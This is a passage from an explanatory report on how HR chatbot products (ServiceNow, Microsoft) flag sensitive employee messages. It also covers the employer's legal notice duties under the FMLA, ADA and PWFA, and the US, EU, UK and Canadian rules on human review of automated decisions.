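ServiceNow's sensitive topic filters flag questions that are similar to sample phrases. The filters are off until an administrator turns them on, and they cover only conversations with ServiceNow's Virtual Agent. According to ServiceNow's *Configure sensitive topic filters* (2026), administrators can write their own sample phrases or generate them with AI, and more samples make detection more accurate.

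ServiceNow links each of the eight filters to a type of HR case. Three open a request for accommodation: those for pay and career advancement, health concerns, and disputes over termination or layoffs. Four open a misconduct report: those for personal issues; ethics and safety; substance abuse; and harassment, violence and discrimination. The eighth, for performance and evaluation, opens a general case.

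Some of these default links are odd. An employee who asks why she was passed over for a raise would get a link to request an accommodation. Someone who asks for help to stop drinking would get a link to report misconduct, although treatment for alcoholism can qualify for FMLA leave. An employee who sees the words "Report misconduct" may well close the window. The links do less harm if the employee chooses live chat, since seven of the eight filters send chats to the employee relations queue. Employers can change the links by editing a script, and should do so before activating the filters.

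The "Proceed, not sensitive" button is useful after a false alarm, but it also lets employees overrule correct flags, and people who don't know they have a legal problem are likely to do so. ServiceNow also stops looking for sensitive topics in a conversation once the employee goes along with the redirection, for example by starting a case. If she opens a case about her bonus and then writes to the assistant, "It stopped after I told my boss I was pregnant," no filter examines the second message. It will be noticed only if the person handling the bonus case reads the rest of the chat.

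There is no HR filter for legal threats either. ServiceNow has a "Threatening legal action" filter, but *Now Assist Guardian CSM filters* lists it as a customer service filter. An employee who writes "I've spoken to a lawyer" may therefore not trigger any filter unless the message also resembles one of the HR topics.

It is hard to tell how well the filters work. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* covers the models that detect both offensive content and attempts to manipulate the software, but it gives no detection rate for sensitive topics.

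### Microsoft's rule for explicit terms

Microsoft's sensitive-topics rule is a template that employers must turn on themselves. Until they do, the template won't provide the behavior described in Microsoft's launch announcement, where the agent directs employees who ask about discrimination or harassment to "a deeper connection point, like a live agent". A different feature, which adjusts the agent's tone when a message seems emotional, is on by default. With the standard settings, the pregnant worker might therefore get a sympathetic answer that no one has reviewed.

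Once turned on, the template still responds only to explicit terms such as harassment, and Microsoft excludes performance concerns and routine benefits questions. These exclusions reduce false alarms, but excluding performance concerns is risky. An employee who gets a poor review just after medical leave has a performance concern and possibly a retaliation claim, but may think of it only as a performance concern.

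The narrowness comes more from Microsoft's instructions than from the technology. Microsoft's *Create and configure agent topics* explains that older agents match messages to trigger phrases, while newer ones use a model to compare each message with a written description of the topic. The template uses the newer method, so the software can recognise a description of harassment that doesn't use the word, but Microsoft's description limits the topic to messages that contain it. An employer can rewrite this description in a few minutes, and probably should.

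The table below shows roughly how each product would handle questions about leave, disability, benefits and dismissal if the employer turned on all of ServiceNow's filters and Microsoft's template and changed nothing else. The entries are predictions based on the filters' names and descriptions, and a real test could give different results.

| Question | ServiceNow | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been here 11 months. Can I take FMLA leave in May?" | Probably misses it, as no filter covers eligibility for leave | Misses it |
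| The pregnant worker's message | Probably catches it under health or termination | Misses it |
| "I can't do night shifts on my new medication." | Probably catches it under health | Misses it |
| "Do I keep my health cover if I drop to 25 hours?" | Probably misses it | Misses it, as a benefits question |
| "They put me on a performance plan the week I came back from surgery." | Probably catches it, but perhaps as a general performance case | Misses it, as a performance concern |
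| Manager: "She was out shopping on a leave day. Can I refuse the absence?" | Uncertain, as no filter is specific to managers | Misses it |
| "They fired me because I'm disabled. Isn't that discrimination?" | Catches it | Catches it |

Microsoft's rule catches only the last employee, who already knows the legal term and is probably better informed than the others. ServiceNow's filters catch more, but they are likely to miss plain questions about eligibility, where a small factual error can lead to a wrong refusal. Both products screen mainly for messages that need a person and don't check whether an answer is right, so an employer that uses either still needs something like the 80-hour check.

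### Ninety caught, 297 false alarms

Widening the filters until they catch every sensitive message would also send HR many ordinary ones to review. Suppose employees send 10,000 messages, of which 100 are sensitive, and a filter detects 90% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It catches 90 sensitive messages, misses 10, and flags 297 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. HR receives 387 flagged messages, fewer than a quarter of which are sensitive.

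This filter sorts about 97% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would sort 99% correctly and be useless. Employers should ask a vendor for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

False alarms outnumber correct flags because sensitive messages are rare, and their share of flags grows as sensitive messages become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were sensitive, the same filter would catch 9 and raise about 300 false alarms. IBM's AskHR handles 2.1 million conversations a year. At the original rates, the filter would raise roughly 62,000 false alarms there and miss roughly 2,100 sensitive conversations.

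DWP's results suggest the example above is, if anything, optimistic. In 2024 its filter detected 79.7% of urgent journal messages, but only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. DWP regards such a low share as normal for a rare outcome. Its training data contained 53,635 urgent messages and about 5.35 million others, close to the one in a hundred assumed above. The real proportion may differ because only a sample of the non-urgent messages was included.

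The true detection rate may be lower than 79.7%. The labels came from staff who had flagged only messages with particular keywords, so an urgent message in unusual words could be labeled non-urgent, and a filter that ignored it would be marked correct. An HR department that builds its test from old harassment complaints would have the same problem, because those complaints don't include people who never used the word "harassment".

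DWP can tolerate these error rates because a flag only moves a message up the queue. Case managers still read the rest of the roughly two million messages a month, so a missed message is only delayed. In an HR assistant that displays its answers, nobody may ever read the ten messages the filter missed.

False alarms can also harm employees. Moveworks warns that its default filter for toxic language can be too broad for HR, and that employers may need to unblock questions such as "how do I report harassment?" Until the employer adds an exception, an employee who asks this may get only a message like "I'm unable to assist with that request". Someone who was already afraid to ask might not try again. According to Snyder, the risk of false alarms is also why ServiceNow leaves it to customers to turn on such guardrails.

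An override makes false alarms less annoying but keeps some real cases from reaching a person. In the example, if 18 of the 90 employees with sensitive messages pressed "Proceed, not sensitive", only 72 of the original 100 would reach a person. If a more sensitive setting raised detection to 95% and false alarms to 8%, the filter would catch five more sensitive messages but wrongly flag 495 more harmless ones, or 99 for each extra catch. That is probably worth it for a threat of suicide but probably not for a complaint about a bonus, so using a single setting for all topics makes little sense.

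An employer can count false alarms by reading the flagged messages, but misses are harder to find. In the example, HR would have to read about 960 unflagged messages to find one miss. It is quicker to write test messages whose correct level is already known. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* record, the developers keep a set of user questions, each with its correct route. An HR department could ask its caseworkers to write a few hundred such messages from memory, in the words employees use.

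An employer would also have to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changed. When Microsoft moved its employee agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3 in May 2026, it warned that ambiguous instructions might now send messages to different topics. An employer's detection could therefore stop working even if the employer hadn't changed any settings.

### An illustration with four levels

The table below shows one way an American employer might combine the criteria, though another employer could reasonably move some rows to different levels. The example is for an assistant that can see the asker's role, start date and recorded hours. The most serious criterion sets the level, and if the assistant can't choose between two levels, it uses the higher one. The same FMLA question appears at levels 2 and 3 because the two employees' records differ.

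| Level | Sample question | What sets the level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How many days of holiday do I have left?" | The answer comes from a record, and an error is easy to correct | Display |
| 1 | "How long must someone work here before taking FMLA leave?" | The assistant only states a rule | Display an approved answer |
| 2 | "Does the dental plan cover braces for my daughter?" | An error could cost money, but she can check before treatment | Disclaim, with a link to the plan; review a sample after release |
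| 2 | "Do I qualify for FMLA leave?" (three years' service, 1,900 hours) | The assistant applies a rule, far from the limit | Disclaim, and explain how to apply; review a sample after release |
| 3 | "Do I qualify for FMLA leave?" (three years' service, 1,190 hours) | The record is within 80 hours of the limit | Display an approved answer on the rule; HR checks the latest payroll and reviews the personal answer before release |
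| 3 | "Can I take paid family leave to care for my boyfriend?" | The answer depends on missing facts, and a wrong "no" could end a valid claim | Ask whether they live together and share finances; review before release |
| 4 | The pregnant worker's message | She discloses a medical condition, fears dismissal and is close to the 12-month limit | Display an approved answer on the routes to leave; open an accommodation case for a reply the same day |
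| 4 | "My supervisor won't stop texting me at night. Who do I tell?" | The message needs a person, although the answer is simple | Display the approved reporting contacts; escalate at once |
| 4 | Manager: "Can I dismiss someone who insists on leave before 12 months?" | A decision may follow that harms someone outside the conversation | Block the generated answer; escalate to an employment specialist and ask the manager to wait |

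## What must an employer do after an employee tells an assistant about illness or harassment?

By asking the assistant her question, the pregnant worker may also have given her employer what lawyers call notice, which means telling an employer about harassment or a need for leave or accommodation. Notice creates duties towards the employee, some with deadlines, and a correct answer from the assistant doesn't fulfil them.

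### What counts as notice

Under the FMLA regulations in eCFR's *Employer notice requirements*, an employee who needs leave for a new reason doesn't have to mention the FMLA. She does have to give enough information for the employer to tell that the Act may apply, along with the expected timing and length of the leave if she knows them. The regulations list pregnancy and being unable to do the job among the facts that may be enough, but calling in "sick" with no further detail is not enough. If the facts are incomplete, the employer should ask for more, and the employee has to answer. An employee who has already taken FMLA leave for the same condition must name the condition or say that she needs FMLA leave.

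Employees must normally give 30 days' notice of leave they can foresee. If circumstances change, they must give notice as soon as practicable, which usually means the same day or the next business day. One example in the regulations is a health problem that forces a pregnant employee to start leave earlier than planned. A worker who tells the assistant on the evening her doctor orders bedrest is therefore acting about as quickly as the law requires.

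Requests for accommodation can be just as informal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal discrimination law. Under its *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002), an employee can make a request in "plain English" and by any mode of communication, and a relative, friend or doctor can make it for her. But she has to link the request to a medical condition. Congress has since broadened the ADA's definition of disability, so these rules now protect more people.

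Under the PWFA, a limitation related to pregnancy doesn't have to meet the ADA's definition of disability. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines the limitation as "known" once the employee or her representative has communicated it to the employer.

A federal guideline reproduced by FindLaw makes an employer responsible for sexual harassment between colleagues if the employer, its agents or its supervisors knew or should have known of it, unless the employer took "immediate and appropriate corrective action". An informal complaint can be enough to give the employer notice, but it has to be recognisable as a complaint. In *Kunin v. Sears Roebuck and Co* (1999), an employee whose colleague was harassing her had asked a supervisor only whether profanity was allowed at work. The supervisor answered and didn't ask why she wanted to know. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided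 that Sears did not yet have notice of the harassment. FindLaw's *Failure to Mention Sexual Nature of Harassment Fatal to Claim* warns that the outcome depended heavily on the facts and that another employer might not avoid liability.

Like that supervisor, an assistant usually answers the question and does nothing more. The table below applies these rules to some typical messages, assuming that telling the assistant counts as telling the employer.

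| Message | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| "I'm sick and won't be in today." | Not FMLA notice, as it gives too little information |
| "I need six weeks off for treatment on my back." | FMLA notice and a request for accommodation |
| "My chair is uncomfortable. Can I have a new one?" | No notice, as it mentions no medical condition |
| "I can't sit in this chair since my back surgery." | A request for accommodation |
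| The pregnant worker's message | FMLA notice and a request for accommodation |
| "Is swearing allowed in the office?" | No notice of harassment, if a court follows *Kunin* |
| "My manager keeps commenting on my body, where do I report it?" | Notice of harassment |

### What the employer must do, and by when

The FMLA has the most precise timetable. According to eCFR, the employer must take these steps:

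- Within five business days of a request for FMLA leave, or of learning that leave may qualify, it tells the employee whether she is eligible. It can do this orally or in writing, and only extenuating circumstances excuse a delay.
- It gives her a written notice of her rights and responsibilities at the same time.
- If it wants a medical certificate, it should normally ask within five business days of her notice. She then has at least 15 calendar days to return it.
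- Within five business days of having enough information, it tells her whether the leave will count as FMLA leave.

Employers must also send an eligibility notice to employees who don't qualify, with at least one reason, such as the number of months they have worked. The pregnant worker's company would therefore have to reply even if she was certain to fall short of 12 months. But a notice that listed only her 11 months' service would repeat the most discouraging part of Gemini's answer. It would satisfy the FMLA's notice rule but omit the accommodation that might keep her employed until her anniversary.

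That possibility should come up in the discussion that the ADA and the PWFA call for after a request. The employer and employee should talk informally about what she needs and what would work. The employer can ask relevant questions and, if the need isn't obvious, request reasonable medical documentation. It can ask her to fill in a form, but under the EEOC's guidance it can't ignore the request she has already made. The PWFA rule, still in force in April 2026 according to eCFR's *29 CFR Part 1636* (2024), forbids an employer to make a worker accept an accommodation that didn't come out of such a discussion. An automated reply that put the pregnant worker on unpaid leave could break this rule if, for example, she would rather work from home.

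The ADA sets no deadline for responding to an accommodation request, but the EEOC expects employers to respond "expeditiously" and gives two examples. In the first, a wheelchair user asks a supervisor for an accessible parking space, and the supervisor neither acts on the request nor forwards it to someone who can. After two months, the EEOC treats this inaction as a denial. In the second, a blind employee waits three months for computer equipment, but there is no violation because the employer ordered it promptly and kept her informed. An employer can therefore take some time to provide an accommodation, but it can't ignore the request.

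An employer must act promptly on harassment, though again there is no fixed number of days. The guideline on harassment by colleagues calls for immediate correction. When the harasser is a supervisor, the employer may be liable even if nobody else knew, but it can have a defence if it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly. *An Employer's Guide to Navigating Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Priorities, Leave Laws* (Garrett and Redmond, 2026) advises employers to report every complaint, however informal, and investigate it at some level.

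The EEOC rescinded its 2024 guidance on harassment in January 2026. Employers lost a reference on what the agency expects, but they must still prevent, investigate and remedy harassment, according to the law firm Day Pitney's *EEOC Rescinds Its 2024 Harassment Guidance* (2026).

### Is telling a chatbot telling the employer?

There appears to be no ruling yet on whether telling a chatbot about a health condition can count as notice to the employer. Jesse Dill of Ogletree Deakins, an American employment law firm, raised the possibility in a 2023 article that BenefitsPRO also published. If an employee mentions a health condition while asking a chatbot about benefits, the employer may have received enough notice of a need for FMLA leave, or a request for accommodation under the ADA. If the chatbot doesn't respond appropriately, the employee may have a claim that the employer interfered with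 her rights or denied them. Dill cites no case.

The ADA guidance offers some support, since a chat message is a mode of communication. The EEOC's *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) gives a closer example, in which a job applicant tells a software vendor hired to run the employer's test that a medical condition makes the test difficult. If the vendor fails to provide an accommodation that the law requires, the employer is probably responsible even if it never heard about the problem. The paper never had the force of law, and the EEOC may since have withdrawn it. The vendor in the example also had staff who could have passed the message on. Still, it would be odd if an employer were responsible for a message to an outside firm's staff but not for one to a program it told its own employees to use.

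Under the FMLA regulations, an employer can require employees to request leave by calling a particular number or contacting a particular person, and can delay or deny FMLA leave if they don't, unless unusual circumstances excuse them. An employer could therefore make a serious argument that an employee who told an assistant about her illness didn't follow its leave procedure. The regulations' example of unusual circumstances is a call-in line that nobody answers, with a full voicemail box. An employee whose only practical route to HR is an assistant that won't discuss her problem is in a similar position. Before an employer can delay her leave for lack of notice, it must also show that she actually knew about the FMLA's notice requirements, which it can do by displaying the required poster and putting the information in the handbook.

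The procedural argument is weaker for accommodations, because an employer can't ignore an initial request that arrives in the wrong form. For pregnancy, the argument may even hurt the employer's case. Pregnant@Work, a legal resource site, summarizes the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act rule and lists the people a worker can tell as a supervisor, a manager, someone who regularly directs her work, HR staff or another appropriate official. The list doesn't include software, but she can also communicate a limitation by following the steps in the employer's accommodation policy. If the policy tells employees to start with the assistant, a message to the assistant is one of those steps.

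The employer could also publish limits on the assistant's role, for example that it gives general information and doesn't accept leave requests or complaints. These limits would be less convincing if the assistant did accept some of those requests. IBM's AskHR accepts vacation requests, so an employee could reasonably think that it accepts requests for medical leave as well. The employer would be in a better position with a narrow assistant that only searches the handbook and gives the leave team's contact details whenever someone mentions a health problem.

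In harassment cases, courts have mostly had to decide which people's knowledge counts as the employer's, so an employer could argue that a program can't know anything. In *Huston v. Procter & Gamble* (2009), the Third Circuit held that an employee's knowledge of harassment between colleagues counts if the employee is senior enough, or manages others, so that such knowledge is important to the job. It also counts if the employer specifically employs that person to deal with sexual harassment. According to Ogletree Deakins's summary, the court reasoned that knowledge passes to the employer when it is material to the duties someone performs for it. The test doesn't fit a program neatly, because a program is not an employee. But the reasoning could still apply to an assistant that an employer sets up to receive harassment reports, because receiving them is its function.

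An employer is also responsible for harassment between colleagues that it *should* have known about. This matters most when the assistant fails to recognise a complaint, which Dill warns may happen if employees use slang or emojis. The message is then in a log that the employer owns and can search. The employer's lawyers would have to argue that it had no reason to look there, although it had invited staff to bring HR problems to the assistant.

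Similarly, under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer has no duty to make reasonable adjustments if it doesn't know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that a worker is disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. The official code of practice adds that an employer can't usually claim ignorance if an HR officer or occupational health adviser learned of the disability in that role. If a worker clearly described a long-term condition to an assistant, an employer that never read the message probably couldn't rely on this exception, because it could easily have read it.

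An American employer with a clear, consistently enforced call-in rule has a reasonable argument under the FMLA that such a message is not notice. Its position is much weaker on accommodations and uncertain on harassment. Relying on any of these arguments would be unwise, because an employer that wrongly treats the message as notice has only sent an unnecessary form, while one that wrongly ignores it may have denied someone leave. Some lawyers already advise on this basis. In *Protecting Companies That Use Chatbots for Certain HR Functions*, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reports checking that clients' chatbots can tell an ordinary day off from sick leave, FMLA leave or an ADA accommodation, and that they pass certain matters to a person.

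Managers' questions are simpler. Suppose the pregnant worker's manager asks the assistant, "She says she needs bedrest but she's only been here 11 months. Can I let her go?" The employer can hardly claim it had no notice, because she has already told a manager. The five business days probably began then, perhaps several days before the manager typed anything. HR may first learn from the manager's question that a deadline is running.

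### Medical details in the chat log

According to the EEOC's 2022 paper, an employer must keep medical information from an accommodation request confidential and store it separately from the employee's personnel file. Ogletree Deakins says this may also apply to details that an employee volunteers to a chatbot. An ordinary chat log is a poor place for those details because IT staff, the vendor's engineers and anyone who checks a sample of answers for quality may be able to read it, and the pregnant worker's diagnosis could end up in a spreadsheet of test questions.

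The employer can move such a disclosure to a restricted leave or accommodation file and limit who can open the original conversation. Reviewers who sample ordinary answers can work from copies without names, although a rare diagnosis in a small office may still identify someone. Escalated messages should go to HR staff who handle medical files, not automatically to the employee's manager. The ADA lets an employer tell managers about necessary restrictions and accommodations, but managers rarely need the diagnosis to act on them. The FMLA regulations similarly bar a direct supervisor from contacting the employee's doctor.

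The choice of product also affects confidentiality. Garrett and Redmond explain that business versions of AI tools typically come with contractual promises not to store prompts or train models on them, whereas consumer versions may do both. But an employer still needs a record of any message that may have given it notice of illness or harassment, so that it can find out what the employee disclosed and when. The record should include the date and time, and few people should be able to read it. Fisher Phillips' *Biggest Mistakes Businesses Make When Deploying AI Chatbots* warns that chat histories can become evidence in litigation, and that two recent federal cases reached nearly opposite conclusions on whether legal privilege protects employees' exchanges with AI tools. An employer should therefore assume that a court may see both the worker's message and the assistant's reply.

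Confidentiality also affects what the assistant asks. Follow-up questions make answers more accurate, and employers are expected to ask for missing facts under the FMLA regulations, but the ADA restricts questions about disability. Ogletree Deakins warns that a chatbot may break these restrictions if it asks about someone's health or asks questions likely to elicit health details. An AI system may also violate the FMLA's rules on medical certificates if it makes employees disclose more medical information than necessary, according to PPI Benefits' summary of a US Labor Department bulletin.

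The assistant can avoid most of this by asking about the need rather than the illness. "When would the leave have to start?" and "How long do you expect to be away?" are enough to open a case. A trained person can ask for medical evidence later if the employer needs it. When an employee reports harassment, the assistant shouldn't promise that the conversation will stay secret. Garrett and Redmond advise managers to promise protection from retaliation and as much confidentiality as an effective investigation allows. The same wording would suit an assistant.

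### Which responses meet these duties?

If the assistant only displays an answer, nobody in HR learns what the employee disclosed. A good answer makes this harder to notice because it satisfies the employee. Lori Welty, a compliance lawyer at the leave software company FINEOS, described a related problem in July 2026 on Seyfarth's *Take It or Leave It*. Someone asks whether an employee who has used 12 weeks of leave has any FMLA leave left, and the AI correctly answers no but doesn't mention that the employee may be entitled to an accommodation under the ADA or the PWFA. Welty thinks nearly correct answers that lack context are more common than outright inventions.

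Even if the assistant correctly explained the 12-month rule, the PWFA and how the two interact, that wouldn't be enough for the pregnant worker. Five business days later, the employer might still not have given her an eligibility notice or discussed an accommodation with her. An approved answer wouldn't be enough either. It could tell her whether she was eligible, since the eligibility notice can be oral or written, but the employer would have to make sure it included everything the regulations require, and would still owe her the written notice of rights.

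Adding a disclaimer such as "Contact HR to confirm" changes little, because the employee may not realise that she has to give notice a second time. Specific instructions are better. If the employer requires leave requests to go through a particular office, including that office's number and a link to the form helps her comply and strengthens the employer's argument if she doesn't. The employer still can't ignore a request for accommodation.

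Blocking the answer avoids giving the employee wrong information, but if the conversation ends there, as it does with Microsoft's sensitive-topics template, no one receives the employee's disclosure. A refusal is also hard to reconcile with the FMLA regulations, under which employers are "expected to responsively answer questions" about employees' rights and responsibilities. An employer can meet that expectation by having a person answer instead of software, but only if the question reaches that person.

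Escalation is the only one of the four that gets the disclosure to someone who can act on it, provided the queue moves fast enough. Suppose the pregnant worker writes on a Thursday. Her eligibility notice is due by the following Thursday if there are no public holidays and the employer counts from her message, which is the safest assumption. If HR opens new cases within three business days, her message may not be read until Tuesday. If payroll then takes two days to confirm her start date and hours, the notice goes out on the last permitted day. A promise to reply "within five business days", which many support teams would consider respectable, would leave no time to check her records. A target of one business day for opening possible leave cases would leave four. Harassment reports should go to someone on duty the same day.

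The case also has to reach a person with authority to deal with it. In the EEOC's parking example, a supervisor received the request and did nothing. The same can happen to a case in the wrong HR queue. If an employer uses AI to answer noncritical HR cases, as ServiceNow's optional workflow does, it should exclude any case that may give it notice of illness or harassment.

Some employees will decline the handoff, for example by pressing ServiceNow's "Proceed, not sensitive" button, but what they have already typed probably still counts as disclosed. An employee can turn down an accommodation, and HR can respect that after a short conversation. A harassment complaint is harder to set aside, because the employer may have to protect other people from the accused manager. The fairest course is to tell employees before they type anything that HR may read and act on messages about health or harassment.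 Some will then decide not to write, so the notice should also name a confidential service they can talk to first, if the employer has one.

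## Which laws and contracts require a person to be involved?

The FMLA and the ADA make it risky to leave an employee's message unread, but neither requires a person to write the reply. Some newer laws do require a person to be involved. Almost all of them cover decisions about people, such as refusing leave or ending a job, not information given to them. Most of these laws therefore don't cover an assistant that only explains the rules, so it is important to know when an explanation becomes a decision.

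### When an answer amounts to a decision

If the assistant tells the pregnant worker, "You are not eligible for leave," and she never applies, the effect is much the same as a refusal. It may be worse, because she could have appealed a formal refusal.

Few laws address this situation directly. The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), comes fairly close. Its definition of a consequential decision includes any "decision, determination, or action" about a person's eligibility in the fields it covers. A flat statement that she doesn't qualify could count as a determination. The employer would probably reply that nobody had determined anything, since HR would have considered a request if she had made one.

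In 2023, the EU's highest court rejected a similar argument from the German credit agency SCHUFA, which said that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise, people would have had little protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, having made no decision, wouldn't have had to. An assistant's answer can influence what happens next just as much. But a bank acted on SCHUFA's score, whereas the pregnant worker acts on the assistant's answer herself, and no ruling appears to cover that situation.

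In the meantime, an employer can reduce the risk through the assistant's wording:

| What the assistant tells her | What it probably amounts to |
|---|---|
| "FMLA leave requires 12 months' service." | Information |
| "Your record shows 11 months. You may have other routes to leave, and HR will decide. Shall I send them your request?" | The rule applied to her case, with the decision left to HR |
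| "You are not eligible for leave." | A decision in effect, if she relies on it and nobody at the company looks at her case |
| "Your leave request has been declined." | A decision, unless the assistant is passing on what HR decided |

The second answer takes no longer to generate than the third and leaves her request open. An employer could forbid the assistant to tell anyone that they are ineligible and use the final check on each draft to catch such statements.

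Answers to managers' questions more easily become part of a decision. If the worker's manager asks whether he can dismiss her and the assistant says yes, he still makes the decision, but the answer may have influenced it.

### The main rules

The rules below differ in what triggers them and in what the person has to do.

| Rule | Trigger | The person's role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
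| Colorado's SB 26-189 | AI output materially influences a decision about employment, insurance, public benefits or certain other matters | Reviews an unfavourable decision on request, where commercially reasonable | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology replaces human decision-making about employment or certain other matters | Hears appeals, unless the business offers an opt-out | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
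| EU AI Act | A system is meant for decisions about hiring, promotion, dismissal or eligibility for public benefits, among other uses | Oversees the system and can override or stop it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Intervenes when the affected person asks | In force |
| UK data protection law | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Intervenes when the affected person asks | In force in its amended form since February 2026 |
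| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision | Makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | In force |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a federal agency's significant decision | Oversees the system and reviews appeals | In force for federal agencies |

### Colorado: an exemption for assistants that only answer questions

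Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. According to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May.

The new act exempts technology that answers questions in ordinary language if it is not marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits people from using its output in them. An employer whose assistant only searches the handbook can meet both conditions with a short policy. A separate exemption covers tools that an individual uses solely to draft, summarise or route information for human review of administrative work. That exemption might cover a drafting tool like Caddy, whose output goes to a supervisor.

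An assistant that also handles requests is harder to exempt. Routine matters such as scheduling don't count as consequential decisions, so approving a vacation day is probably safe. But if the employer set up the same assistant to refuse medical leave, it would struggle to argue that the technology wasn't configured for consequential decisions. The conditions apply to "the technology", so the whole assistant could lose its exemption because of one such function. An employer has a similar problem if it lets managers ask about dismissing particular people, especially if it knows that they act on the answers, because a policy that everyone ignores is weak evidence of what the employer intended.

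It is also unclear whether the act covers a refusal of leave. A dismissal should qualify, because the act applies to employment and counts employees among the people it protects. The draft rules published in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), give employment examples about choosing candidates for interview and recommending promotions. The act also covers insurance claims and other decisions that affect access to benefits, but it largely exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include most employers' health plans. That exemption doesn't extend to decisions about employment.

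If the act does apply and the outcome is unfavourable, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The affected person can then ask for meaningful human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act requires a reviewer who:

- has authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
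- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

For the pregnant worker, the primary evidence would include her start date, payroll records and doctor's note. A reviewer who read only the assistant's summary of her case wouldn't meet this standard. The 30 days run from the decision, and the act sets no deadline for the review, so she could give birth before anyone reconsidered her leave. And if she never applied because of what the assistant told her, the employer may not realise it has anything to explain.

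Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and employers will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee, so frequent inspections are unlikely.

Colorado passed a second law in 2026 on conversational AI services, with duties such as telling users they are talking to a machine. It probably won't affect employers' own assistants, because the August draft excludes tools that only a company's workforce can use, through a restricted login. The exclusion wouldn't cover an advice charity's public chatbot.

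### California: a person's involvement can take a tool out of the rules

California's regulations apply only when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that to count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If an HR specialist meets all three conditions before refusing leave, the regulations don't apply. Colorado's act might still apply, because it also covers output that influences a human decision.

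If the regulations apply, the business must tell people in advance and let them either opt out of automation or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Small employers are mostly exempt because, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the regulations cover businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, with personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or with more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

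Colorado's law also extends to decisions about access and eligibility, while California's regulations are limited to the "provision or denial" of something. The pregnant worker who never applies for leave therefore has a weaker argument in California, where the employer could say it hadn't denied her anything.

California also has civil rights rules on automated employment decisions. According to Garrett and Redmond, they prohibit systems that discriminate against applicants or employees, and they require employers to keep records. These rules are a reason to check the assistant's output, but they don't require a person to review each decision.

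### Europe: a postponed duty and an older right

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Its high-risk class for employment covers systems used to recruit workers, monitor and evaluate them, or make decisions about their working terms, promotion or dismissal. Another class covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that explains the parental leave policy doesn't fit either class, though it might if the employer also used it to decide who gets leave.

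Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The employer or authority must assign this work to people with the necessary training and power to act. These rules don't require a person to approve every output in the employment or benefits classes. One supervisor might oversee thousands of conversations by watching for problems and intervening when necessary.

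These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which contain the oversight requirement and the employer's duty to assign trained people. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date.

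Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a general right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Letting software refuse unpaid leave would probably trigger Article 22, but using an assistant to explain the leave policy would not, unless a court applied the reasoning in the SCHUFA case to the assistant's answer.

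Britain relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in many more cases if they tell people about the decisions and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, even if a manager clicked "approve" without reading anything. The older, stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. If the pregnant worker had been in Britain, her employer would normally have needed her explicit consent to let software refuse her request based on her diagnosis. If the software had considered only her length of service, the looser rules would probably have applied, even though she made the request because of her health.

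### Governments' rules for their own decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making matches human involvement to risk. Before a federal department automates a decision, it answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, based partly on how long the effects would last and how easily they could be reversed. The system can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. This resembles the test of harm and reversibility suggested earlier for an HR assistant, except that the directive assigns one level to a whole system. A department would need to divide its systems carefully so that one difficult kind of case doesn't raise the level for all the others, or receive too low a level because it is grouped with easy ones.

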